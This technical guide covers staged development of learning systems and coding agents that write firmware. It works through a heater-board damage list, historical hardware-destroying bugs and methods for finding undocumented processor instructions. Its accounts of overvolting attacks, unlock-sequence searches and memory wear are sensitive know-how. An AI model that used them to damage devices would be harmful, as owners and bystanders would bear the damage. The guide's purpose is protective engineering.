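# Developing learning systems that run code on real hardware: stages, simulated machines and readable code

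## Why learning systems that run low-level code need stages

A learning system is a program that improves by trial or from data. Some learning systems write or send low-level code, which addresses a processor or its attached devices directly. A search program may write the configuration of a chip, and a trained controller may set the rotor speeds of a drone. A coding agent, a language model with access to tools such as a compiler, may write the permanent program of a circuit board and install it. Mistakes at this level can overheat a part, wear out a memory or stop a device from starting, and the damage can remain after the program that caused it has ended. Developers can limit the harm by working in stages. They first run the code on a software imitation of the machine, then on real hardware, and later release it to users. The code moves to each new stage only after it has met conditions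 written down beforehand.

### How code reaches hardware

A processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one after another. Each instruction is a number that stands for a small operation, such as adding two values or copying a value to an address. Most addresses refer to memory, but some refer to registers, which are small storage cells in the chip. Writing to a control register changes what the hardware does. For example, one bit may put a voltage on a pin, and another may switch a light sensor from visible light to ultraviolet. Code uses registers to control peripherals, the devices attached to the processor, such as sensors, motor drivers and radios.

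A microcontroller puts a processor, memory and the connections to peripherals on one chip. A typical mid-range car has about 30 of them, according to *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (Ma, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025). The software inside a microcontroller is called firmware. NIST, the US standards institute, defines firmware as a program that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power.

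Developers replace firmware by flashing. A compiler turns their source code into a binary image, a small program already on the device (the bootloader) writes the image into permanent memory, and a reset starts the processor on the new code. Developers can replace a bad image by flashing another, as long as the bootloader is intact. If the bad image has also destroyed the bootloader, ordinary repair may fail, leaving the device "bricked". Regenscheid warns in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* that an attack on a computer's firmware could leave the system inoperable, perhaps permanently. A learning system can cause the same damage by accidentally writing the wrong bytes to that memory.

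### Code beneath the operating system

An ordinary desktop program cannot easily do any of this. The processor runs it at a low privilege level. If the program attempts a forbidden operation, the processor stops it and hands control to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and devices. A circuit called the memory management unit also confines each program to the memory the kernel has assigned it. When a faulty program crashes, the kernel reclaims its memory and the rest of the machine keeps running.

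These protections work because the kernel runs beneath the program, but low-level code often runs in that lower layer itself. RISC-V, an openly published processor design, has three main privilege levels: user, supervisor and machine. Machine mode has "unfettered access to the whole machine" and, according to RISC-V's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13*, is the first mode the processor enters at reset. Chips for simple embedded systems may have only machine mode. On those chips, the only protection against faulty code is an optional lock on some regions of memory.

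Even when a chip offers protection, developers seldom use it. Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined 1,797 firmware images for the Arm Cortex-M, the most widely used family of 32-bit microcontrollers. Only 10 ran any code at a reduced privilege level, and 1,773 did not use the memory protection unit, a circuit that can block access to chosen regions of memory. Since 1,458 of the images were for chips from one maker, Nordic, the proportions may not hold for cars or factory controllers. But when firmware runs all its code at full privilege, a fault anywhere can compromise everything, including the protection unit's settings. A limit that the firmware cannot remove therefore has to be set outside the firmware.

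### Three kinds of learning system

Evolutionary search generates candidates, scores each one, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best. It sends the machine a whole configuration or program at a time. The classic example is Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), in which a genetic algorithm configured a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuitry depends on the bits loaded into it. Each candidate's score came from a measurement on the real chip. McDaniel notes in a set of slides on the experiment, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, that no configuration could damage that particular chip, so the algorithm could try anything. Few machines with a heater or a motor can run any configuration or program without damage.

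Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a function from sensor readings to commands, to raise a numerical reward. Learning changes the commands that the motors receive many times a second, though the program on the device may stay the same. Drone developers usually leave a conventional low-level controller between the policy and the rotors, but the policy in *Crazyflow* (2026) sends rotor speeds directly, so a bad command goes straight to the rotors. The policy learned to hold a position after about 12 seconds of training in simulation, then followed a test path on the real drone with a typical error of about 14 cm.

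A coding agent sends source code, which a compiler turns into firmware, and issues commands to tools that flash an image, reset the board or change a parameter. It makes far fewer attempts than the other two kinds of system, but a single attempt can include anything the processor can do. Its errors tend to look reasonable. *Letting an LLM write embedded code*, an article by Ac6, a firm that trains embedded developers, identifies invented registers as the main failure. The model produces a register name that fits the thousands of drivers in its training data but does not exist on the target chip. The compiler may accept the name, and the write then goes to a reserved register without raising an error. Ac6 gives no counts and sells courses on the subject, but *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern of firmware that compiles cleanly and fails on the hardware because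 one bit is wrong.

### The example board

An invented heater controller serves as the example here, so that the argument can use specific numbers. A 3.3 V microcontroller switches a 40 W heater through a transistor, and the heater warms a 100 g aluminium block that must not exceed 80 °C. A sensor measures the block's temperature. A separate settings memory holds the target temperature and the calibration values, and its maker rates it for 100,000 writes.

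Warming a gram of aluminium by one kelvin takes about 0.9 joules, so warming the block by one kelvin takes about 90 joules. At full power, the block warms by 40 / 90 ≈ 0.44 K per second if no heat escapes. Starting at 20 °C, it reaches the limit after 60 × 90 / 40 = 135 seconds. On the bare board, only the firmware switches the heater off, so if it hangs with the heater on, a person has a little over two minutes to notice.

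### Why the real machine is the wrong place to start

The case for stages has three premises. The simplest is that learning takes many trials. In *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2023), a simulated drone needed about 300,000 steps of interaction before its controller flew fairly reliably, which took 18 seconds on a laptop. At an assumed 100 commands a second, a real drone would need 50 minutes in the air, much of it under a controller that could not yet fly. The example board is also poorly suited to so many trials. If a search tried 1,000 candidate controllers, each requiring a 135-second warm-up and 100 writes to the settings memory, heating alone would take 37.5 hours, not counting cooling, and the 100,000 writes would reach the memory's rated limit.

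Some actions on real hardware can't be undone. Trial and error assumes that a failed attempt results only in a low score and that the next attempt starts from the same state. If an attempt wears out memory or bends a rotor, the developer loses the part and every later trial measures a different machine. *Inverted Landing in a Small Aerial Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a small drone in simulation to land upside down and did no further training on the real one, because the manoeuvre involves collisions and useful training would have required too many of them.

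The third premise is that no complete list of dangerous actions exists, because manuals do not cover everything a chip can do. Developers therefore cannot solve the previous two problems with a filter that blocks every action on such a list. Some processors have instructions that their makers never documented. Many have modes for factory testing. RISC-V, for example, allows for a debug mode, partly for this purpose, with even more access than machine mode. An evolutionary search can reach undocumented parts of the chip because the manual does not constrain it, and a coding agent can reach them just as easily by guessing register names.

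Learning on hardware need not take many trials, which weakens the argument for stages. *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports training a controller on a real drone by fitting a model of its motion to recorded flights and planning with that model. The final versions used 2,608 data points at 25 per second and 9,655 at 50 per second, or about two and three minutes of data. Yet the drone crashed during the work, and the paper gives the hardware's limited lifetime as one reason why performance peaked before the data ran out. Fewer trials make damage less likely overall, but a single bad flash by a coding agent can still do irreversible damage.

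The value of stages also depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A developer with plenty of cheap boards that can't hurt anyone may reasonably skip the simulation and lose a few boards. Stages are worth the effort when a board is expensive, when it can burn someone, or when the same firmware will go to thousands of devices.

### What agents now do

Coding agents already work on real boards. An engineer at Bitcraze, which makes a small research drone called the Crazyflie, was using a coding agent to develop firmware but ended up testing by hand and copying logs back to the model. Bitcraze's *Embedded development with AI agents* describes a command-line tool that lets the agent do this itself. In experiments with development boards, the agent could work almost alone once it could flash the firmware, read the console output and reset the board. The version for the Crazyflie adds parameters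 and log variables. In one example, the engineer asked for a new log variable showing free memory, and the agent (Claude Code) wrote and built the code, flashed the drone and checked that the variable appeared. The engineer calls the tool an experiment and wants a human to stay involved.

Restricting a system to three functions does little to limit it, because one of them, flashing, can load any program, and that program can do whatever the chip can do. Adding functions widens the system's reach further. Bitcraze's *Crazyflie CLI*, which the company describes as friendly to AI agents, can also erase some memories and order the drone to take off. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) puts a more useful restriction on commands. Its agents write firmware and operate radio equipment, but separate code checks the declared transmit power and frequency before any command reaches a device.

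Agents have also written operating-system code. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, the security researcher Suiche (2026) describes having Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 write a kernel in the programming language Rust, organised like that of Windows NT. The model produced about 5,100 lines in about 38 minutes of active work. The real Windows kernel has millions of lines, so this is a small core, not a replacement. The new kernel booted in QEMU, an emulator, which executes the processor's instructions in software. Over the next eight days, Suiche extended it, mostly with another Anthropic model, until it could load unmodified Windows drivers and run a few Microsoft programs. A later version, presented in *nanokrnl*, boots in an emulator inside a web browser. None of these accounts describes a boot on a physical PC.

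The emulator let the model recover from mistakes quickly. In Suiche's follow-up, *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, a boot takes about eight seconds, so a crash loses roughly that much time. The model needed few boots. It had already found two timing bugs with quick tests on the host computer, one of which would have jammed the circuit that delivers interrupts, and the kernel passed its fourteen self-tests on the first boot. But the model wrote those tests itself. Suiche concedes that nobody has tested the kernel with large numbers of random inputs or checked its possible states systematically, and he says that writing code is much faster than checking it. Nothing trusted runs beneath a kernel to catch its errors, so a successful boot in an emulator makes the code worth examining but is weak grounds for installing it.

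### The stages

The work has five stages. In the first, the simulated machine, the learning system makes its many attempts on software that imitates the processor, the peripherals and the physical process, so an overheated block requires only a restart. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) notes that simulation also allows many runs under the same conditions. In the second stage, the audit, people and checking tools examine the system's chosen code for problems that the simulation could not reveal. The code then runs on guarded hardware, a real board with protections that the firmware cannot switch off, such as a separate cut-out that disconnects the heater. Next, limited deployment puts the code on a small number of devices in ordinary use, where developers can watch them and restore the old firmware. If those devices work properly, the code goes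 into wider use. Before each move to the next stage, the code must meet a set of written conditions, called a gate. If a developer changes the code after the audit, it counts as new code and goes back to the simulated machine.

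## List what the code could damage

Before building the simulated machine, the developer lists the parts of the real one and works out what would ruin each. This is feasible because a machine has a limited number of parts, whereas nobody can list every dangerous thing a program might do. The damage list has a row for each output, each control register that changes something physical, and each memory that keeps its contents without power. If the simulation leaves out a harm, a learning system that trains in it has no reason to avoid the action that causes that harm.

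### How to fill in the list

The circuit diagram and the parts list are a better starting point than the existing firmware, because a learning system may use a part in any way the wiring allows, including ways the firmware never does. Chips often share a bus, a set of wires that carries commands to all of them. Each chip on the bus needs its own rows, even if the program has no reason to address it.

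For each row, the developer first writes down the worst action the code could take, allowing for any value, in any order, at any rate and for any length of time. The developer does not consider yet how likely that action is.

The next entry is the time to harm, measured from the start of the action to the first lasting damage. The developer calculates it from the datasheet's limits, assuming the machine is in the worst state that occurs in normal use. This time determines what kind of protection could work. If damage takes an hour, a person may notice the fault in time, but only a circuit can stop a fault that does damage in a millisecond.

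The list needs to include how each kind of harm can be undone, if it can be. Some faults disappear after a restart. Others require loading a new software image over the usual cable, attaching a special programming device to the chip, or replacing a part. A five-minute repair on a workbench may be impractical if the device is at the top of a mast.

The last entry is whatever would stop the harm, and it counts only if the code under test cannot switch it off. A resistor or a separate thermal cut-out (an interlock) counts, but a temperature check inside the firmware does not, because the learning system may rewrite the firmware. If nothing would stop the harm, the developer has to add a protection, choose a different part or accept in writing that the board may be lost.

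### Too much current or voltage

A digital output contains two transistors. One can connect the output's wire to the supply, at 3.3 V on the example board, and the other can connect it to ground, at 0 V. If two outputs share a wire and one connects it to the supply while the other connects it to ground, current flows from the supply to ground through both, limited by little except the transistors' own resistance. Developers seldom connect two outputs on purpose, but one bit in a register usually decides whether a microcontroller pin is an input or an output. If that bit is wrong, a pin meant to read a sensor can become an output connected to the sensor's output.

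The example board's sensor sends its readings along such a wire. Assume that each output has a resistance of 25 ohms when it is on, and that the datasheet allows 25 mA per pin. (A real list needs the figures for the actual chips.) The current is then 3.3 / (25 + 25) = 0.066 A, or 66 mA, more than two and a half times the limit. Each transistor gives off 0.066² × 25 ≈ 0.11 W of heat, which is a lot for its size.

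The real current would probably be lower, because the resistance of these transistors rises as they carry more. A pin might also survive a short conflict, since the limit is only the point at which the maker stops guaranteeing the part. The list should still treat the harm as immediate and permanent, especially as an inexpensive 330-ohm resistor in the wire would prevent it by holding the current to 3.3 / 380 ≈ 8.7 mA.

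Agents can already make this mistake. The program ZeroClaw lets an AI agent control microcontrollers and other devices. Its documentation, *Hardware subsystem*, warns that such "voltage fights" damage pins. It also warns that writing to an unfamiliar device on a bus can damage sensors, so it makes sense to give every chip on the bus its own rows.

Too high a supply voltage can destroy a processor. The insulating layers inside its transistors are extremely thin and break down if the voltage across them is too high. The chip also heats up, because its power use rises roughly with the square of the voltage. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) demonstrated this on a server whose voltage regulator, the component that powers the processor, accepted commands from software. They raised the supply to about 2.84 V, against a specified maximum of 1.52 V, for about a millisecond at a time. The processor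 failed permanently within a few seconds, and a second one of the same model failed the same way.

Two processors are a small sample, but they are enough to enter the harm in this row as very fast and irreversible. Chen and Oswald trace the problem to the regulator, which had no fixed upper limit on its voltage, and warn that better protection for the firmware that commands it might not be enough. A limit built into the regulator would work whichever program sent the command. The example board has a simpler solution, a regulator that supplies 3.3 V and takes no commands.

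In a milder case from the same study, Chen and Oswald turned off the voltage regulator on a server from another maker, ASRock, though they could not control the voltage precisely. The server then stayed down until someone disconnected and restored its power by hand. None of its parts had failed, but an administrator working remotely could not have brought it back.

### Too much heat

The example board's block warms by about 0.44 K per second at full power. Warming by 55 K, from a room temperature of 25 °C to the limit of 80 °C, takes 55 × 90 / 40 ≈ 124 seconds if no heat escapes into the air. If the block loses 0.3 W for every kelvin above room temperature, it takes about 160 seconds, only about half a minute longer. Losses would have to reach 40 / 55 ≈ 0.73 W per kelvin to keep the block below the limit with the heater permanently on.

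Two minutes is also too long an estimate for a board in use. If the controller hangs with the heater on while holding the block at 70 °C, only 10 K of margin remain, and the block heats through that in about 23 seconds. The shorter time belongs in the list because a person at the next desk might react within two minutes but can't be relied on to react within 23 seconds.

It is harder to say whether the harm can be undone, because the answer depends on what surrounds the part as well as on the part itself. The aluminium block is unaffected by 80 °C and will cool, but by then a plastic mount may have softened, or someone may have been burned by touching the block.

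### Safe commands in a harmful order

Commands that are safe individually can do damage in combination. The oldest example is the Z1, a programmable mechanical calculator that the German engineer Konrad Zuse built from 1936 to 1938. It calculated with sliding metal rods, which put too much stress on one another if they moved at the wrong moments. Rojas (1996), in *Sixty Years of Computation*, reports that even on the finished machine, programmers had to avoid instruction sequences that could damage it. Zuse rebuilt the Z1 in the 1980s for a Berlin museum, where in 1994 somebody accidentally ran one of these sequences and slightly damaged the machine.

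Zuse's later machine, the Z3, used electrical relays. According to Rojas, an engineer who badly designed the internal steps of an instruction could cause a short circuit that destroyed hardware. This was a risk for the machine's designer. Some retellings say that programs could damage the Z3 in the same way as the earlier machine, but Rojas gives no sequence of finished instructions that would have harmed a Z3.

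The example board has no moving parts, but its heater transistor has the same kind of weakness. A transistor wastes almost no power when it is fully on or fully off, but it heats up while changing between the two, because it carries some current and blocks some voltage at the same time. If each change takes a microsecond, it loses about 40 W × 1 µs / 6 ≈ 6.7 microjoules. (The factor of 6 comes from averaging over a steady change with an ordinary heater as the load.) Switching on and off once a second wastes almost no power, but at 100,000 times a second the loss is 2 × 6.7 µJ × 100,000 ≈ 1.3 W. If this transistor can get rid of only 1 W without a heat sink, it will overheat, though no single command was wrong. A search scored on how steady the temperature is could well arrive at such rapid switching, because faster switching gives finer control.

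A related problem affected the Commodore 1541, the floppy disk drive for the Commodore 64 home computer. According to Commodore's *Service Manual Model 1540/1541 Disk Drive* (1985), a stepping motor, which turns by a fixed angle for each command, uses a metal band to move the read/write head. Each step moves the head half a track, and the control circuit selects the direction and number of steps. If the steps continue after the head reaches the end of its range, the mechanism hits a stop.

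According to CSM Software's repair guide, *1541 Disk Drive Alignment Program* (1985), the blow can make the cam, the part that carries the band, slip on the motor's shaft. The motor then turns to the correct position for a track, but the head sits beside the track and the drive has trouble reading disks. The guide calls this "by far the most common source" of alignment problems. CSM sold the program that went with the guide, so it had a reason to stress how common the fault was, but Commodore's own fault table also lists the stop and the alignment as things to check when the drive cannot find a file.

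The drive also struck these blows in normal operation, hammering loudly whenever it formatted a disk or met an unreadable block, though popular accounts present them as a way for a hostile program to wreck it. An owner could repair the harm by loosening the motor's screws, turning the motor until the head lined up with a specially made calibration disk, and tightening the screws again. The evidence is even weaker for the Commodore PET, an earlier computer with a "killer poke" said to destroy its screen, since there is no known case of permanent damage. These stories are useful for finding rows to add to a list, but the entry on whether the harm can be undone should come from a service manual or a test.

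For the 1541, the time to harm should be counted in impacts, because one impact may do nothing while a later one moves the cam. A robot arm or a valve that closes against its seat can wear in the same way. If the maker states how many impacts the part can take, the developer should record that number, and otherwise treat every impact as harmful.

### Memory that wears out

Flash memory stores a value as electric charge in a cell. It cannot replace an old value directly, so it erases a whole block of cells and then writes the new values. Each cycle of erasing and writing leaves some electrons trapped, and in time the memory can no longer read the cells reliably. Error correction fixes the first errors but fails when there are too many. *Apps Can Quickly Destroy Your Mobile's Flash* (Zhang, Zuck and colleagues, 2019) gives a limit of up to 100,000 cycles for older cells that store one bit each.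 Modern cells store two to four bits and last only 1,000 to 3,000 cycles.

A single program can wear out a phone's memory, even though the memory spreads writes over many cells. When Zhang and colleagues wrote continuously to several devices, two cheap phones stopped working within two weeks, although the app doing the writing had no special privileges. An 8 GB memory chip reached the end of its rated life after about 140 hours. It had taken the equivalent of about 1,240 complete rewrites, while a common estimate assumes 3,000. A developer who relies on a general figure for a type of memory may therefore overestimate its life by a factor of two or more.

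Ordinary apps did not cause this damage. Zhang and colleagues found that many wrote very little and the others wrote in bursts too short to matter. A learning system may behave more like the test program, since it repeats its trials day and night. A memory that has used 95% of its life passes the same functional tests as a new one, so a developer has to count the writes to track wear.

The settings memory on the example board is rated for 100,000 writes. If faulty firmware saves the target temperature once a second, the memory reaches that limit after 100,000 seconds, or 27.8 hours. If the firmware saves the value in every pass of a control loop that runs 100 times a second, the memory reaches the limit in 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes. The board would appear to work normally during a short demonstration. For the memory to last ten years, the firmware can write to it about 27 times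 a day on average.

Zhang and colleagues propose a limit of this kind for phones. The owner or maker chooses a lifespan, and the operating system divides the remaining writes among the apps, slowing down any app that uses too many. On the example board, nothing runs beneath the firmware to enforce a limit, so the developer needs a physical safeguard, such as a switch on the memory's write-protect pin. The switch blocks writes during trials, and someone flips it to allow them only when the board has to save a setting.

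### Lost firmware and settings

A device can also stop working because it has lost the information it needs to start, even if all its parts are sound. In August 2008, people testing a new version of the Linux kernel began to report broken Intel network cards. Corbet (2008) explained in *e1000e and the joy of development kernels* that the kernel was corrupting the card's permanent memory, after which the card no longer worked. The developers could not reproduce the fault reliably, and anyone who triggered it had to repair or replace the hardware before trying again. The suspected causes were graphics software and the card's driver, e1000e.

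The cause was ftrace, a tool that records which functions the kernel calls. Rostedt (2008) describes the fault in *disable CONFIG_DYNAMIC_FTRACE due to possible memory corruption on module unload*. Recording every call slows the kernel down, so ftrace saved the address of each call and later replaced the call with an instruction that does nothing. When the kernel unloaded a module, a removable piece of its code, ftrace kept the module's addresses. On 32-bit machines, the kernel could then reuse those addresses for a device.

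A developer's account on Launchpad, the bug tracker for the Linux distribution Ubuntu, explains how the fault damaged the network card. The e1000e driver was allocated a range of addresses that was still in ftrace's records. The driver used the range for the registers that control the card's permanent memory. To replace the old call, ftrace then used an instruction that writes to an address only if its contents match an expected value. This comparison was a last safeguard, but the instruction has no defined effect on device registers, and it put random values into them. Depending on the values, the card changed single bytes of its memory or erased a whole block.

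Ftrace had nothing to do with networking, so a review limited to code that uses the card would have missed it. A damage list would have included the card's memory because the processor could write to it, whatever program was running. A commenter on Launchpad makes a similar argument, accepting that ftrace was faulty but saying that the driver had a bug too, since it should never have let one random write destroy the card. The commenter thinks the team was lucky that ftrace was the cause, because it finally gave them a way to reproduce the fault. An isolated error elsewhere in the kernel might have broken cards without anyone finding out why.

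The loss was often reversible. Corbet passed on the advice to save a copy of the card's memory in advance, since the card could probably be restored from it. Seifried (2009), in *Security Lessons*, says that recovery was possible with a standard Linux utility and that Intel had reportedly released copies of the firmware for people who had none. Saving a copy of every permanent memory takes a few minutes, and the list can then give the remedy as "write the copy back" instead of "replace the part".

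A copy helps only if the machine can still start or a programmer can reach the memory. A modern PC's startup firmware, UEFI, keeps its settings in permanent memory on the motherboard, and Linux presents these settings, or variables, as files. A command that deletes everything therefore deletes them too. In January 2016, Linux users were discussing a report that someone had made a motherboard useless by deleting these files. In *Remounting efivars as ro to safeguard hardware. Best practice?*, graysky (2016) asked whether everyone should now block writes to them.

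Properly written firmware would have replaced the missing settings with defaults. In *efi*, the note accompanying the resulting change to Linux, Jones explains that some laptops stored data there that the firmware needed to start and could not recreate. He blames the firmware, but adds that it should not be easy to break a machine by accident. Jones considered it impractical to work out which variables were safe to delete on every laptop, so Linux began to protect all of them by default, except those on an allow-list.

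Lost settings can also make the heater run too hot. Suppose a stray write changes the calibration value in the example board's settings memory, so that the board reads 25 K too low. A correct control program with a target of 60 °C will then hold the block at 85 °C while reporting 60 °C. If a memory holds values that affect the heater, its row in the list should also include the heater's limit.

The microcontroller's firmware needs several rows, because the repair depends on what the code has overwritten. If the bootloader is gone, someone has to connect a programmer to the chip's programming port. Many microcontrollers also have protection bits that permanently disable that port, to stop competitors from copying the firmware. We assume that the example board's chip has them, so code that sets those bits and destroys the bootloader leaves a chip that no one can repair. For this sort of reason,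 ZeroClaw treats flashing as a special case and always requires a person's approval, which helps only if that person can tell what the firmware image will do.

### The finished list for the example board

The list below describes the bare board, and most of the protections in the last column still have to be added. The protection bits are the most serious entry because writing to them once and then erasing the bootloader would permanently ruin the chip, and nothing on the bare board prevents this. A developer who keeps this chip has to check each image for code that sets those bits before flashing it, and have a spare board ready. The times for the transistor and the firmware are cautious assumptions, and the others follow from the calculations above.

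| Part | Worst action | Time to harm | Can it be undone? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin on the sensor wire | Drives against the sensor: 66 mA, limit 25 mA | Treat as immediate | No; replace the damaged chip | 330-ohm resistor in the wire |
| Heater | Stays on at full power | 124 s from 25 °C; 23 s from 70 °C | The block cools; burns and softened plastic remain | Separate thermal cut-out |
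| Heater transistor | Switches 100,000 times a second: 1.3 W, limit 1 W | Under a minute | No; replace the transistor | Heat sink or larger transistor |
| Settings memory, cells | Repeated writes up to the rated 100,000 | 27.8 hours at 1 a second; under 17 minutes at 100 a second | No; replace the memory | Switch on the write-protect pin |
| Settings memory, contents | Wrong calibration value, so the block overheats | One write, then as for the heater | Yes, from a saved copy | Write-protect switch; thermal cut-out for the heat |
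| Firmware, bootloader intact | Overwritten with a bad image | Under a second | Yes, by flashing a saved image | Nothing on the board; keep a saved image |
| Bootloader | Erased | Under a second | Yes, with a programmer on the chip's port | Hardware lock on that part of memory |
| Protection bits | Port disabled for good, bootloader erased | One write and one erase | No; replace the microcontroller | Nothing on the board; check the image and keep a spare |
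| 3.3 V supply | None; the regulator takes no commands | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fixed regulator, already fitted |

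## Find undocumented instructions and test modes, and block them

A damage list compiled from datasheets leaves out hidden functions, such as undocumented instructions and commands that only a device's maker uses. Developers can find some of these by searching a spare chip, but no search finds them all. Developers therefore also need a check that blocks any code using functions they have not approved.

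### Where hidden functions come from

A processor decodes each instruction by working out from its number which operation to perform. Designers of early microprocessors had few transistors to spare and often left out the circuits that would reject numbers with no assigned operation. Such a number still activates whichever circuits the decoding logic connects to it. Motorola's 6800, introduced in 1974, had 256 possible operation codes, of which the company listed 197 as valid. In December 1977, Gerry Wheeler described some of the other 59 in the magazine *BYTE*. Two of them made the processor read every memory address in turn, over and over, without using what it read, until someone reset it. Wheeler called the instruction "Halt and Catch Fire".

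Motorola's engineers found a way to remove this fault while designing the 6802, a later version of the chip. They kept it because their colleagues in production wanted a fast test for the 6802's 128 bytes of built-in memory, and the fault made the processor step quickly through every address. It became Motorola's first built-in self-test for a microprocessor. Makers now usually plan their test modes from the start, and they have little reason to describe them to customers.

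Some undocumented instructions are a chip maker's own additions, and others run on processors before the manuals list them. RISC-V sets aside part of its instruction numbers for chip makers to define, and a maker's description may be incomplete. *Breaking the x86 ISA* (Domas, 2017) found that an older processor ran a group of instructions that Intel's manuals did not list until December 2016. The manuals now describe them as reserved instructions that do nothing, presumably to keep the numbers free for later use.

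A processor can also mishandle an instruction that it should reject. The Pentium F00F bug, discovered in 1997, is named after the first digits of the faulty instruction's code. The instruction normally compares a value with eight bytes of memory and may replace them, but the faulty version specified a register instead of a memory address. The processor should have stopped the program and run the operating system's error routine. But the code also included a prefix that locks the connection to memory, and the Pentium wrongly used the lock while looking up the error routine. A locked read has to end with a locked write, and because there was no such write, the processor stopped until someone reset it.

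Any program could halt a Pentium this way without special privileges, but Intel knew of no commercial software that generated the code. Operating systems worked around the bug by rearranging the table of error routines so that the lookup caused a different fault first, which released the lock.

### The command that erased CD-ROM drives

Makers also build in servicing functions, such as commands that replace a device's firmware. In October 2003, the kernel of the new Mandrake Linux 9.2 accidentally triggered one. It sent CD-ROM drives the FLUSH_CACHE command, which overwrote the firmware on certain LG models and made them unusable, according to Zeus News' *Mandrake Linux ate my CD drive*. Many Dell and HP computers contained LG drives.

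FLUSH_CACHE tells a CD writer to finish writing any data it still holds. As *Linux causes damage to LG CD-ROM drives (Dells) ?* (2003) explains, new kernel code used the command to find out what kind of drive was present. A writer should carry out the command, while a read-only drive should do nothing or return an error. The LG drives were read-only, but they treated the command as an order to load new firmware.

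There are two explanations for this. Mandrake's Juan Quintela says that LG appears to have reused the command for firmware updates (*Official Mandrake stance on LG drives*, forwarded by Brooks, 2003). He says the specification lets a read-only drive ignore the command but not give it another meaning. A commenter, hentosh, blames a mix-up between two command sets that such drives share (*Mandrake Linux 9.2 and self-destructing CD-ROM drives*, 2003). According to hentosh, the same code meant "flush" in one set and "update firmware" in the other, and the drive failed to check which set the command belonged to. Neither account comes from LG. In both, the kernel's programmers sent a standard command and could not have learned from the specification what it would do.

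The kernel developer Jens Axboe, posting as axboe (2003) in *How did they figure this out?*, says that a similar kernel change had already destroyed two drives in a test lab at the Linux company SUSE about two years earlier. He traced the damage to the FLUSH_CACHE command, but LG did not fix the drives and the kernel kept sending the command. A message quoted in *LG CD-ROMs again* (2003) explains that by December 2003 owners could restore a dead drive with a procedure from LG's website. Developers who add such a drive to a damage list should therefore search for failure reports as well as read the specification.

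### Why trial and error finds hidden functions

A random search isn't limited to the commands in the manual, so it can reach a hidden function quickly. Suppose the example board's settings memory takes one-byte commands, which allows 256 codes. The datasheet lists six, and one of the other 250 starts a factory test that erases the chip. Firmware written from the datasheet could run for years without sending that code.

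A search that sends random codes has a 1 in 256 chance of hitting a particular code on each trial, so it needs 256 trials on average, or 25.6 seconds at ten trials a second. The chance of hitting it within the first minute is 1 − (255/256)^600 ≈ 90%. A search that tries the codes in order takes at most 25.6 seconds.

Makers often protect a dangerous function with an unlock sequence. If the memory erases itself only after receiving two particular bytes in a row, a search that sends ten random pairs a second will trigger the erase after 65,536 / 10 ≈ 6,554 seconds on average, or 1.8 hours. With a four-byte sequence, the average is 13.6 years at ten tries a second.

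This protection is weaker against a search that learns from the device's responses. If the memory responds differently after each correct byte, the search can find the four bytes one at a time, in about 4 × 25.6 ≈ 102 seconds. A coding agent may not need to search, because a driver or leaked service manual in its training data may contain the whole sequence.

Training in simulation does not remove this risk. If an emulator treats an unknown code as an instruction that does nothing, evolutionary search does not select against it, and such codes can build up in a program that performs well. They may first take effect when the program runs on the physical chip.

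### Searching one processor for instructions

The processors in most PCs use the x86 instruction set, whose instructions are 1 to 15 bytes long. Fifteen bytes allow 256^15 ≈ 1.3 × 10^36 combinations, which would take about 4 × 10^19 years to try at a billion per second. Random sampling would cover almost none of them, and generating instructions from the manual's rules would miss the undocumented ones. Domas found a way to skip nearly all the combinations without using the manual.

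His program starts with 15 zero bytes, runs them as an instruction and measures how many bytes the processor used, which is two. It adds one to the last of those bytes and runs the result. It keeps incrementing that byte as long as the instruction's length and the type of error stay the same. When either changes, it moves to the new last byte and increments that one. Once it has tried all 256 values of a byte, it goes back to the byte before.

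The search skips most values of the constants in instructions. For example, if the last four bytes of an instruction hold a number to be added, that number has about 4.3 billion possible values, but changing it does not change the instruction's length. The search therefore tries only 256 values in each of the four positions, about 1,000 in total. This reduced the 1.3 × 10^36 combinations to about 10^8.

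No manual gives the length of an undocumented instruction, so Domas measured it with the processor's memory protection. An operating system divides memory into pages and can forbid the processor to run code from some of them. Domas placed the first byte of each candidate at the end of a permitted page and the rest on a forbidden page. If the instruction is longer than one byte, the processor tries to fetch the next byte from the forbidden page and reports a page fault at the boundary. The program then moves the candidate back by one byte and tries again. When the fault at the boundary disappears, the number of bytes on the permitted page is the instruction's length.

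The next error shows whether the instruction exists. If it doesn't, the processor reports an undefined instruction. If it exists but only the kernel may use it, the processor reports a lack of privilege. An ordinary program can therefore detect instructions it is not allowed to run. Domas compared the results with the output of a disassembler, a tool that translates machine code into readable instructions according to the published manuals. An instruction that the processor accepts but the disassembler does not recognise is probably undocumented.

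Domas ran the search on nine processors and found undocumented instructions in chips from Intel, AMD and VIA. On an old Pentium, the search found the F00F bug again. On a processor he did not name, it found a new instruction that halted the machine from an ordinary program, and he confirmed the result under three Linux kernels and two Windows kernels. (The comparison also revealed emulators that misread valid code.)

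The search shows that an instruction exists but not what it does. Several of Domas's finds are probably duplicates of documented instructions. Because the search skips most constants, it could miss an instruction that misbehaves only when it contains a particular constant.

### Comparing processors from different makers

To find instructions that do the wrong thing, a tester needs something to compare their results with. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) compares the results from different processors. Two RISC-V chips, even from different makers, should give the same result for any instruction that both support, so a difference points to a fault in one of them. The comparison doesn't require the chips' designs, which makers seldom publish.

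A server generates short sequences, usually of three instructions, and starting values for the registers. It sends each sequence to several processors, which run it and return any changes to registers and memory, and any error. The tool excludes instructions whose results vary on a single chip, such as those that read a clock counter. If two processors disagree, the server saves a small program that reproduces the difference, and a person works out the cause.

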